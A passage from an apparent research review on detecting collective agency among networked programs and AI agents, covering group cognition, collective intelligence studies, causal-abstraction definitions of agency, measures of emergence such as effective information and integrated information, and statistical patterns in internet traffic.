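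In *Recognizing Group Cognition* (2010), Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone argued more generally that groups have cognitive abilities that depend on how the members are organised and are more than the sum of individual abilities. Similarly, rearranging the bricks in an arch may make it fall down, even though their total weight stays the same. One of the paper's cases was an experiment in which people guessed numbers, received scores from a hidden formula and saw some or all of the other players' guesses. Groups of similar people did better or worse depending on who could see whose guesses. When one range of numbers scored best, groups in which everyone saw every guess found it fastest. When several ranges scored well, groups whose members saw fewer of each other's guesses could do better, because full visibility drew everyone to the first good answer.

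Dependence on organisation does not distinguish agents from other systems, since traffic jams have it too. In *Macrocognition* (2014), the philosopher Bryce Huebner argued that groups can have minds, but he excluded groups whose structure carries out the plans of a few powerful people and groups whose behaviour arises from members following simple rules. He also excluded groups that only do the same kind of thing as their members already do. This leaves groups of specialists who pass partial results to one another, as he thought specialised parts of a brain do. His first two exclusions correspond to human direction and scripted automation, which the travel website's owner would also have to rule out.

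Robert Rupert, another philosopher, objected that individual minds and their tools already explain the data. In the cockpit, one pilot reads a card, forms a belief about the speed and moves a marker, and the other pilot sees the marker and acts on it. If we can explain every step this way, we don't need to attribute a further thought to the cockpit itself.

Theiner and his co-authors thought that anyone who rules out group cognition in advance should explain why cognition would occur at only one level. Neurons may account for every step of a person's thinking, and we still say that people have thoughts. Dennett's reason for doing so is that it makes prediction far easier. Rupert's objection is strongest where describing the group as a whole has no comparable advantage. It has little advantage in the cockpit, where there are only two pilots and we know what each is doing. For a network of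 programs, the equivalent of Rupert's explanation would be each program's task and the messages it receives, and any claim of collective agency has to improve on that explanation.

### Intelligence tests for groups

Psychologists have tried to measure the abilities of groups directly. Since 1904 they have known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they summarise with a statistic called the general intelligence factor, or g. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor, c, in groups. They asked whether a group's success at one task predicted its success at others beyond what its members' intelligence could explain.

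They first randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, who spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements, and then played checkers against a computer. The groups' scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.28. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation and the next for only 18%, which is similar to the pattern for individuals. A group's score on the first factor, c, correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The members' average intelligence correlated with that result at 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

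In a second study of 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor explained 44% of the variance and the second explained 20%. Woolley and colleagues also gave the study's final task, an architectural design problem, to 63 people working alone. Intelligence predicted how well these individuals did, but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict how well the group did. Groups had a higher c if their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes, and a lower c if a few people dominated the conversation.

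A common factor alone would show nothing about the group. Suppose three people work in separate rooms and we average their scores. If we do this for many randomly chosen trios, the averages will correlate across tasks as strongly as individual scores do, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. We would find a "group" factor even though the members had never met. The argument for c therefore depends on its weak correlation with the members' own intelligence, which was only 0.15 when Woolley and colleagues combined their two studies.

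Other researchers have challenged both the factor and its independence from individual ability. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation in performance on many tasks. In the first of the 2010 studies, for example, c correlated 0.38 with brainstorming performance, so it explained about 14% of the variation. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried. Such groups do badly on every task, and a few of them can make unrelated tasks look connected.

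Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies and attributed about 80% of the differences between groups to the members' individual intelligence. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), Bates and Gupta found no significant relationship between collective intelligence (c) and turn-taking, social sensitivity or the proportion of women, all of which had predicted c in the original research.

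Two reviews published in 2021 reached different conclusions from much of the same literature. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group collaborated best predicted its collective intelligence, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. Anita Woolley and Thomas Malone, two of the original researchers, co-wrote the review.

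*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) counted 19 samples, only seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. All the independent attempts to reproduce the factor, c, had failed partly or completely, while all the others had succeeded. In the pooled results, c had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, compared with 0.06 for the members' average intelligence. However, the 0.06 came from only five samples, and three earlier reviews had found correlations averaging 0.28 between members' intelligence and group performance.

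Later studies have also disagreed about whether one factor is enough. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found that two factors fitted their data better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the 1,356 groups and favoured a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

Even if c, the collective intelligence factor, is real, it measures only how capable a group is at pursuing goals, all of which the experimenters set. The tests also require a group whose members are known and willing to take them.

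### One agent in a simpler causal model

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent when a simpler causal model, with one rational agent in place of the group, correctly predicts what happens under interventions. Their definition doesn't require shared intentions or test scores.

A causal model consists of variables and rules for how each depends on others. Researchers usually assume that they can change one rule without affecting the rest. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) points out that this assumption fails when the model contains strategic agents. If a shop changes its refund rule, for example, its customers may change how they shop. A "mechanised" causal game therefore has one layer for events, such as a purchase, and another for the rules that produce them, such as the customer's policy, and these rules can depend on one another.

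Jørgensen and colleagues start with a detailed model of the members and a coarse model of the group. They then need two translations. The first, τ, turns detailed events into coarse ones, and the second, ω, turns changes in the detailed model's rules into changes in the coarse model's rules. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if

P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y))

for every change y that ω covers, and also when nobody changes anything. V stands for the events in the detailed model and V* for those in the coarse one. An investigator can either make a change and then simplify, or simplify and then make the change, and should get the same probabilities both ways. The group is a collective agent if the coarse model contains one decision-maker in its place whose policy is always the best one for some utility function, given the rules of everything else.

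One example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's goal is to choose actions that the critic scores highly. Neither has the goal of obtaining the reward, but the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

Suppose there are two actions and two states of the world. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. An accurate critic gives these scores:

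Action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

Action 1: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

The actor picks action 1. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the scores become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A model with a single reward-maximising agent and no critic predicts both of these choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models predict the same choice for all values of these probabilities.

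Treating the actor and critic as one agent solved a puzzle about their incentives. A standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither has any incentive to influence the state of the world, but the combined agent does, because the state determines its reward. An investigator who checked the parts one at a time could therefore miss the incentive of the whole. The one-agent model can represent changes to the world and its rewards, but not changes to the critic. If someone tampered with the critic so that it always rated action 0 highest, the actor would choose action 0 whatever the reward, and the one-agent model would be wrong.

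Two agents that share a goal do not necessarily count as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two separate agents may get stuck at 0, because either would get nothing by switching alone. The one-agent model does not allow for this outcome, so it is not a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, since both then pick 1.

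The same could happen to a fleet of AI agents with the same instructions. Reaching the better outcome would not be enough to show that they are a collective agent, because two separate agents can reach it too.

### Countries as agents

Agents with different goals can also form a collective agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens to see how far this depends on the voting system. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

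U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the total, but a, b and d differ from person to person. The interventions reduce a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

The coarse model replaces each country's citizens with one agent that has a utility function of the same form, with its own values A, B and D. The five countries then settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its pollution alone:

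q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country. They tested it on 500 new interventions and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the pre-intervention pollution levels.

| Voting system | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
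|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves system, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level that maximises the sum of their utilities. This sum has the same form as one citizen's utility, so the country is exactly an agent by construction. The remaining error comes from training. Under median voting, the country is closely approximated by an agent. Under the random dictator system, one citizen chosen by lot decides for the country. Each choice is rational for that citizen, but nobody can predict it from the preferences of the whole population.

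The simulation is less informative about how to detect agency. The baseline assumes that countries do not respond to interventions, so almost any sensible model would beat it, including one without agents. The coarse model is also very flexible. For any five pollution levels, some set of values for A/B makes the formula produce them exactly, and the network could compute these values from the preferences of all 1,000 citizens. The model could even fit a country that followed a fixed script and set its pollution in proportion to its citizens' average value of a. It would represent that country as an agent that does not care about total pollution. A harder test would fix the translation in advance and compare the result with a good model that has no agents. The simulation is still adequate as a proof of concept, which is how Jørgensen and colleagues present it.

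### What fixed scripts cannot become

One of their theorems, Proposition 16, is directly relevant to networks of simple programs. It concerns a strong abstraction, a valid one in which investigators can produce every setting of the coarse model's rules by some change to the detailed model. It has two further conditions:

- The rule of each part in the group stays the same whatever happens to the rules of everything else.
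- The translation of the group's inputs loses nothing, so different detailed inputs always count as different inputs in the coarse model.

If these conditions hold, the group never changes its policy to suit its surroundings, so it is not a non-trivial agent.

The proof compares any two sets of surroundings in the coarse model, each produced by some change to the detailed model. The parts follow the same rules in both, so they respond to any given input with the same probabilities. Translating the detailed model into the coarse one keeps different inputs distinct, so the group's responses in the coarse model also have the same probabilities. The group's policy is therefore the same in every set of surroundings.

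By this argument, a billion fixed programs that meet the conditions are no closer to being a non-trivial agent than ten are. This contradicts the old expectation that a network would become intelligent once it had enough parts.

The second condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose each script that visits the travel website searches the site map when a page has moved and waits when the server is busy, but the owner's log records both cases as "error". While the server is overloaded, most visitors respond to an error by waiting. After the owner moves the pages, most respond by searching, and soon find what they want. In the log, the visitors seem to have changed their policy to suit the new situation, but no script changed its rule. The owner could remove the illusion by recording the two errors separately.

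Memory creates a similar difficulty. A program with fixed instructions can learn by changing the data it stores. If we treat everything in its memory as an input, its rule never changes, but otherwise the rule appears to change with experience. Proposition 16 doesn't show that fixed instructions never produce learning, because its result depends on which description we use.

The proposition also does not rule out weaker kinds of goal-directedness. A group of thermostats can keep a building at a steady temperature, and an observer can predict the temperature from that goal, even though no thermostat changes its rule. The proposition does not apply to groups of AI agents that revise their methods when circumstances change, because they do not meet the first condition. Such groups might form a collective agent, or they might get stuck like the two agents that chose 0 and 0.

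### Testing the definition on the internet

To apply the full definition, an investigator would need to know which programs belong to the group and be able to change their rules. The investigator could, for instance, give ten of the 400 visitors to the travel website a different task and see whether others took over their old work. If each visitor had only two possible sets of instructions, there would be 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹²⁰. Testing even a sample of these would require access to the programs, and no observer can intervene in this way across the internet because the programs belong to many different people.

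The website's owner can change the site, which is one part of the visitors' surroundings, so the owner can make only a limited claim that the visitors respond to changes in these pages as a single agent would. That claim might fail if someone changed a visitor's instructions or cut the connection between two visitors. Accidents such as a failed server or a broken cable sometimes make larger changes, but they tend to affect many programs at once, and the observer may not know which ones. The definition also describes groups whose members have settled into stable policies, but programs that learn from each other can cycle through policies without ever settling, and new programs constantly arrive on the internet.

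## Measures of emergence and what they detect

No observer can apply the full definition of a collective agent to the internet, but other researchers leave goals aside and ask only whether a whole has organisation that its parts lack. Several have written formulas that score this, which are attractive for a search of the internet. An investigator needs to know which systems without goals also score highly before treating a high score as evidence.

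### Patterns that only a simulation can predict

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau called a system's property weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulating the system. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to work through the system's steps one by one. Bedau contrasted this with strong emergence, in which the whole has a power over its parts that does not come from them. He found that idea "uncomfortably like magic" and of little use to science.

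His main example is the Game of Life, the source of Dennett's gliders. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Under this rule, a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows wildly and throws off gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. When run, it settles down after 1,103 steps. No general method can determine which patterns settle, because people can build a general-purpose computer out of Life patterns, and no general method can determine whether a computer program will stop.

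By this standard, emergence is very common. Bedau thought that all complex systems probably have it, and plenty of everyday software qualifies, since programmers often have to run a program to find out what it will do. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* objects that the definition even counts randomness at the level of the whole as emergent, and proposes a test of compressibility instead, much like Dennett's test for a real pattern. That test excludes noise but still counts the glider as emergent, although the glider shows no sign of a goal. If an "eater", a cluster that destroys gliders, lies in its path, the glider moves straight into it.

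Some weakly emergent patterns look purposeful. Bedau describes a model, devised by Norman Packard, in which simulated creatures search a grid for food. Genes control how each creature responds to its surroundings, and another gene sets its mutation rate, the chance that its offspring's genes will differ from its own. A low rate preserves good genes, while a high rate supplies new ones. In most runs the rates fell to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, close to where earlier experiments had produced the fittest populations. In control runs, where natural selection could not act on the mutation rates, they drifted in no consistent direction. The experimenters then scrambled the behavioural genes of every creature at once. Mutation rates rose sharply, then fell back after the creatures became efficient again.

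The population passed this perturbation test. An observer could have predicted the mutation rates fairly well by assuming that the population wanted to stay well adapted, though no creature could sense or choose its own rate. Whether we should call the population goal-directed depends on how many other disturbances it can cope with. Weak emergence does not help us decide, because simulation is also the only way to derive the aimless wandering of the control runs.

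### Effective information

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed a way to measure "causal emergence", in which a description of the whole captures causes better than a description of every part. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, bases the comparison on effective information (EI). An experimenter puts a system into each of its states equally often, and EI is how much the chosen state reveals about the next one. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The formula is

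EI = (1/n) Σ D(next state after i ‖ next state on average)

where n is the number of states, the sum runs over every state i, and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities after state i differ from the average.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to one of those three, and from state 4 it never moves. If the experimenter tries all four equally often, each of them also comes next a quarter of the time. The calculation is then:

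States 1, 2 and 3: log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/4) = 0.415 bits each

State 4: log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits

EI = (3 × 0.415 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.81 bits

If we group states 1 to 3 as A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. The EI is 1 bit if the experimenter tries A and B equally often. The grouped description has fewer states but no randomness, and Hoel concludes that causation is stronger at the higher level. He compares the grouping to an error-correcting code, which gets a message through a noisy line by not relying on differences that noise would blur.

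Researchers have since looked for causal emergence in brain scans and gene networks. Klein and colleagues analysed protein networks from more than 1,800 species, according to the review *Emergence (2025)*. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems (2023)* gives the example of a gas, whose molecules collide at random even though the laws of thermodynamics reliably describe the gas as a whole. Because a gas has no goal, causal emergence alone cannot be evidence of a goal.

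### Whether the higher level is really stronger

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017) that the gain is a "normalization issue". In the four-state example, trying every detailed state equally often puts the system in A three-quarters of the time, but the grouped calculation puts it there only half the time. If both calculations use three-quarters, the grouped description carries ¾ × log₂(4/3) + ¼ × log₂ 4 = 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one. If both use one half, both descriptions carry 1 bit. The gain appears only when we compare experiments that use different frequencies for A. Aaronson also pointed out that the exact state must always be at least as useful for prediction as the group, because anyone who knows the state can work out the group.

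The gain also grows as we add useless detail. Hoel shows that if there are more states like 1, 2 and 3, the EI of the detailed description falls towards zero while that of the grouped one stays at 1 bit. With a thousand states in all, the detailed description has an EI of about 0.01 bits. An investigator who divided "error" into hundreds of codes that occur at random could therefore find much more causal emergence in the same traffic than one who did not. The grouping with the highest EI can also combine states that behave differently. In another of Hoel's examples, it puts seven states with different probabilities of what comes next into one group.

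Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that the measure can identify useful descriptions and connects it with Dennett's real patterns, but denies that it reveals any extra causal power. He argues that changing the state of the whole always means changing its parts, and that the two calculations differ only in how we describe the system.

Hoel replied in his 2016 paper that the experimenter's choice of states reveals a causal structure that already exists, much as a randomised trial does, and that a similar distribution might sometimes occur in nature. Aaronson answered that many other distributions might equally occur in nature.

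In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) concedes that the original theory needed an equal distribution over states to find emergence, and says that the new version does not. The new version scores each scale by how reliably causes produce their effects and how specific the effects are to their causes. It then adds up the gains from one scale to the next, so several scales can contribute rather than only one. Hoel still recommends trying the states of each scale equally often, because otherwise we would have to weight the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms involved.

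The new version does show a gain in the four-state example, even when both descriptions put the system in A three-quarters of the time. On one of its two scoring methods, the score is the information carried divided by log₂ of the number of states, which gives 0.81 ÷ 2 = 0.41 for the detailed description and 0.81 ÷ 1 = 0.81 for the grouped one. Both carry the same information, but the grouped description scores higher because it has fewer states to predict. This may be a good reason to prefer it as an explanation, but it is hardly a sign that something new is happening in the system.

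Other recent proposals keep much of the original approach. *A Law of Emergence (2025)* claims that causal power peaks at middle scales, and tests each scale with interventions as random as the chosen state of the whole allows. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality (2026)* combines EI with a measure of synergy. It still tries the states of the whole equally often, but lets an investigator group the causes while leaving the effects in full detail. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining (2026)* describes a later correction, which requires that the grouped state also predict the detailed one to a set accuracy. In the four-state example, someone who knows only that the system is in A would guess the exact state correctly one time in three.

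All these methods require either searching for the best way to group states or choosing a grouping in advance. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, ten in 115,975 and twenty in more than 50 trillion. Hoel suggests shortcuts for large systems. Even with them, nobody can put the internet into each of its states to see what happens next, which is a more basic obstacle.

### Information that no part carries alone

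Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, can work from observation alone. It divides what two sources X₁ and X₂ reveal about a target Y into four amounts: redundancy R, which either source provides; U₁ and U₂, which only one of them provides; and synergy S, which requires both. If I stands for the information that one thing carries about another, then

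I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁ and X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or rule, which gives 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they are the same. If both inputs are random, neither reveals anything about the output on its own, but together they determine it. The three quantities on the left are therefore 0, 0 and 1 bit, so the whole bit is synergy, as with the secret key split into two halves.

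Other cases are less clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. An "and" gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each input alone carries 0.31 bits about the gate's output, and together they carry 0.81, so the synergy could be anything from 0.19 to 0.50 bits depending on how we define redundancy. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which give different values. The number of unknowns also grows from 4 with two inputs to 18 with three and more than 7 million with six.

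Fernando Rosas and colleagues used these ideas to define causal emergence in *Reconciling emergences (2020)*. They imagine an investigator who has plenty of data on all the relevant variables but no prior knowledge of how the system works. The investigator proposes some feature V of the whole, such as the total number of active programs, and calculates

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xⱼ now; V next)

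where the sum runs over the individual parts Xⱼ. If Ψ is above zero, the whole predicts its own future better than the parts do when we add up what each reveals separately. The investigator can conclude that V is causally emergent, with "causal" meaning only that one thing helps to predict another.

The criterion gives a negative score when programs simply share a common cause. Suppose 400 programs switch on and off together, alternating with a clock. Each program's state predicts the next total as well as the current total does, with 1 bit of information, so Ψ is 1 − 400 = −399 bits. But one central script can produce a positive score. Suppose it assigns a random 0 or 1 to each of the 400 programs every second, constrained only so that the number of ones alternates between even and odd. No single program's digit helps predict whether the next count will be even or odd, but whether the current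 count is even or odd determines it. Ψ is therefore 1 bit, the highest possible for a feature with two values, even though the programs have no goal and have never been in contact.

A negative score is equally weak evidence that emergence is absent. The measure subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it, so agents that coordinated through a shared message board could score far below zero because they had all read the same messages.

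The scores are also hard to estimate from real data. A full account of 400 programs with two states each would need probabilities for about 10¹²⁰ combinations, and no record could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Rosas and colleagues' criterion avoids this by comparing V with one part at a time. But in a finite record, chance coincidences make even unrelated variables seem slightly informative about each other. With 1,000 observations of two-valued variables, the average error is about 0.0007 bits per part. Over 400 parts this adds up to 0.29 bits, enough to hide weak emergence. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems (2026)* is devoted to this problem.

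Hoel objects to any measure of causation that depends on how much the recorded states vary. In a ring of components that each copy their neighbour, every component fully determines the next, but if they all start at zero, the record contains no information. He is right that such a record cannot reveal the causes. But an observer who cannot intervene has only the record, and so can only make a claim about prediction.

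### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory defines a quantity, Φ, that measures how much of a system's cause-and-effect structure would be lost if we divided the system at its weakest point. A collection of unconnected programs has a Φ of zero, because we can separate them without losing anything. Tononi proposed Φ as a measure of consciousness, but researchers looking for emergent intelligence could in principle use it only to check whether a network is one connected whole or several independent parts.

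In 2014 Aaronson objected that Φ can be made as large as one likes with a big enough grid of very simple logic gates, even if the grid does nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted the result and replied that such a grid would be conscious. His reply may be consistent as a defence of a theory of consciousness, but it removes any reason to treat a high Φ as a sign of intelligence or goals. A low Φ does not rule out intelligence either, because Φ is zero for any network in which signals only travel forwards, however capable, including AlphaGo's move-proposing network.

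Calculating Φ for a large network is also infeasible. There are 524,287 ways to divide 20 parts into two groups, and about 10¹²⁰ ways to divide 400. Evaluating each division requires knowing how the parts would respond to every possible state, including states that never occur. *Emergence as the conversion of information (2021)* adds that Φ, like EI, can rise when we describe a system at a higher scale, so an investigator would also have to search through the possible ways of grouping parts into larger units.

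### Systems that change their own rules

Kagan and colleagues, who hold that only systems that change their own rules can have agency, express their three classes as equations, where I is the input, R is the response and ε is random noise:

| Class | Equation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| I | R = αI + ε | The system scales the input by a factor α that does not depend on it |
| II | R = T[I] + ε | A fixed rule T transforms the input and may use a memory of earlier inputs |
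| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | Each response changes the rule for the next input |

They simulated one device of each class. The Class I device was a simple thermostat switch. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The Class III device was a memristor that also adjusted its sensitivity according to slow averages of its past activity.

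One test plots the output against a regularly repeating input. The thermostat produced straight lines. The ordinary memristor produced a loop, because its response to a given input depended on what had come before. It retraced the same loop each time, while the adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted. In a second test, Kagan and colleagues raised the frequency of the input from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the strength of the response over successive four-second windows. The adaptive memristor's response grew markedly, while the ordinary memristor's settled at a constant level. They also measured the delay between changes in input and output, which was zero for the thermostat, constant for the ordinary memristor and slowly increasing for the adaptive one.

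Kagan and colleagues accept that belonging to Class III is not enough for agency, since a single electrical component with an automatic sensitivity control belongs to it. They also distinguish such adaptation from learning, in which a system changes its behaviour to pursue a goal or reward.

The tests could mislead someone investigating the internet. Many ordinary programs wait one second after a failed request, then two, then four. Their delay grows with experience, as the adaptive memristor's did, but their rule stays the same. The classes also depend, as Proposition 16 did, on what we count as memory. If we count the current rule Tₜ as memory, then G is a fixed rule and a Class III system becomes Class II.

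### Organisation without a goal

A traffic jam can last for hours while every car in it is replaced. It often moves backwards along the road as cars leave at the front and join at the back, and an observer can predict its movement without tracking individual cars. If we close the road behind it, the jam shrinks and does nothing to draw in more cars.

Markets are harder to judge because they respond to disturbances. When a harvest fails, the price of wheat rises, some buyers switch to rice and the remaining wheat lasts longer. The traders' separate efforts to make or save money explain these events. A description of the whole market can also predict them well, and someone might say that the market is trying to ration wheat. A high score for emergence would not show whether the market has a goal beyond the traders' own, and the same is true of a network of AI agents.

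Effective information (EI) can rank a goal-seeking system below one with no goal. Suppose a network of thermostats brings a building to 20 degrees within an hour, whatever the starting temperature. If we record the temperature once an hour, every state leads to the same next state, so the current state gives no information about the next one and EI is zero. A clock hand that moves through four positions in a fixed order has an EI of 2 bits, the maximum for four states. We could raise the building's score by counting the thermostats' dials as part of the system, because different settings would then lead to different temperatures. The score would still not depend on whether the building reached those temperatures despite an open window or a broken heater.

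## Statistical patterns in internet traffic

An observer who cannot control the internet's state can still record its traffic. The times and sizes of messages are enough to calculate many statistics, some of which resemble those researchers have found in brains or in language. For each of these patterns, however, researchers have also found a simple process that produces it.

### Bursts at every timescale

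Computers send data in small pieces called packets. Engineers used to model packet arrivals as a Poisson process, in which packets arrive at random and independently of one another, roughly as calls do at a telephone exchange. In this model, traffic is uneven from one hundredth of a second to the next but smooth over longer periods, because the random highs and lows average out.

Real traffic turned out to be bursty over a wider range of timescales than Poisson traffic. *On the Self-similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic (Extended Version)* (Leland, Taqqu and colleagues, 1994) analysed hundreds of millions of packets recorded between 1989 and 1992 on local networks at Bellcore, an American telephone research company. The researchers plotted the number of packets per interval, lengthening the interval tenfold at each step from 0.01 to 100 seconds. The plots looked alike, with bursts made up of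 smaller bursts, apart from a hint of a daily cycle at the longest scale. Artificial Poisson traffic with a similar rate and packet size looked like featureless noise once they averaged it over a few hundred milliseconds.

Traffic that looks the same at every timescale is self-similar, and the Hurst parameter H measures how strongly. Suppose we average the traffic over m consecutive intervals. If the intervals are independent, the variance of the average falls as 1/m. In self-similar traffic it falls only as m^(−β), where β is between 0 and 1, and

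H = 1 − β/2

H is therefore 0.5 for independent intervals and approaches 1 as distant intervals become more strongly correlated. In a normal hour in August 1989, β was about 0.4, so H was about 0.8. Averaging such traffic over 1,000 intervals would reduce its variance by a factor of only 16. Packet counts from normal hours in all four recording periods had an H between about 0.85 and 0.95.

Human brain activity shows a similar pattern. Linkenkaer-Hansen, Nikouline and colleagues (2001), in *Long-Range Temporal Correlations and Scaling Behavior in Human Brain Oscillations*, reported that the strength of brain rhythms at one moment is correlated with their strength minutes later. Leland and colleagues also found that traffic usually became burstier as more computers were active, although engineers had expected it to become smoother. Both findings might seem to support the idea that a network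 becomes intelligent once it has enough parts.

### How independent sources produce the pattern

Willinger, Taqqu and colleagues (1997), in *Self-Similarity Through High-Variability*, explained the Bellcore pattern without assuming any coordination between the computers. They separated the traffic by pairs of communicating computers and found that each pair alternated between sending and silence. The lengths of these periods were heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a period lasting longer than t falls roughly as t^(−a), with a below 2. If a is 1.2, a period is about 16 times more likely to exceed one minute than ten. If periods instead ended at random, with an average length of one minute, the factor would be about 8,100.

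We can derive H from a in a few steps, provided that a is between 1 and 2. Suppose a source is sending now. To find the probability that the same period is still going k seconds later, we add up t^(−a) over all t greater than k, which gives something proportional to k^(1−a). The correlation between the source's activity now and its activity k seconds later falls at the same rate, so β = a − 1. If many such sources are independent, both their variances and their covariances add up, and the total has the same correlation as a single source. Therefore

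H = 1 − (a − 1)/2 = (3 − a)/2

With a = 1.2, β is 0.2 and H is 0.9. The correlation at 1,000 seconds is still a quarter of the correlation at one second, even though the sources are independent. If the silences are also heavy-tailed, the smaller of the two values of a determines H.

Crovella and Bestavros (1997), in *Self-Similarity in World Wide Web Traffic*, traced the long periods further back. They modified the Mosaic browser in Boston University's computer science department to log what people fetched, then analysed 575,775 requests by 591 users in early 1995. In the four busiest hours, H was between 0.7 and 0.8. Many quieter hours did not look self-similar, which they attributed to low demand.

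Transfers had an a of about 1.2 because a few files were enormous. Crovella and Bestavros then surveyed 32 web servers and found that the sizes of all the files on them closely matched the sizes of the different files that users in their study had fetched. They concluded that the files available on the web mattered more than people's choices among them. The silences had an a of about 1.5, mainly because people sometimes spend a long time reading or doing something else. The formula then predicts an H of 0.9, higher than Crovella and Bestavros measured. The formula describes a very large number of sources that transmit at a constant rate, and a department with 37 workstations only approximated that.

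File sizes may not be the only cause of self-similar traffic. Most web traffic in those years used TCP, a set of rules by which a sender slows down when packets go missing and speeds up again when they arrive. Hága, Pollner and colleagues showed in *Self-generated Self-similar Traffic* that parallel TCP connections can produce self-similar traffic by themselves. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) describes how researchers tested the two explanations by shuffling recorded traffic, which removed the effects of TCP but kept the heavy tails. The long-range correlation remained, so TCP was not needed to explain it. *The Dynamics of Internet Traffic* (2008) calls independent on-and-off sources the dominant explanation, with the most support from theory and data. Both explanations involve only scripted automation and the habits of human users.

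### Zipf's law and random typing

Kelly modelled his search for anomalies on SETI, but some SETI researchers have looked for a more specific pattern. Zipf's law describes how often words occur in a text. If we rank the words from the most to the least common, the frequency of the word at rank r is roughly proportional to

1/r^s

where s is close to 1. The tenth most common word is therefore about a tenth as common as the first. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the frequencies form a line with a slope of −1.

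To prepare for judging an alien signal, the SETI researcher Laurance Doyle and his colleagues checked signals from several species against Zipf's law. Nautilus' *Dolphins Are Helping Us Hunt for Aliens* reports that the species ranged from squirrel monkeys to cotton plants, and that the researchers divided dolphin recordings into units wherever they found silence. According to The World (2019), Doyle found that the whistles of two infant bottlenose dolphins had a much flatter distribution at first and did not follow the law until the dolphins were 20 months old. He compared this with the babbling of human babies.

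Whether a signal fits Zipf's law depends partly on how researchers divide it. Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language* describes a team that cut birdsong at uncommon transitions between sounds, a method inspired by how babies may find word boundaries, and found a close match to the law. Researchers studying internet traffic would have even more choices, because a "word" could be a packet, a page request or a whole visit.

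The psychologist George Miller showed in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence* (1957) that random typing can produce nearly the same law. Suppose a keyboard has 26 letters and a space, and someone presses each key with probability 1/27. A "word" is whatever appears between two spaces. Each extra letter makes any particular word 27 times less likely, but there are 26 times as many possible words of that length. Frequency therefore falls by a factor of 27 each time rank grows by a factor of about 26, and the exponent is

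s = ln 27 ÷ ln 26 ≈ 1.01

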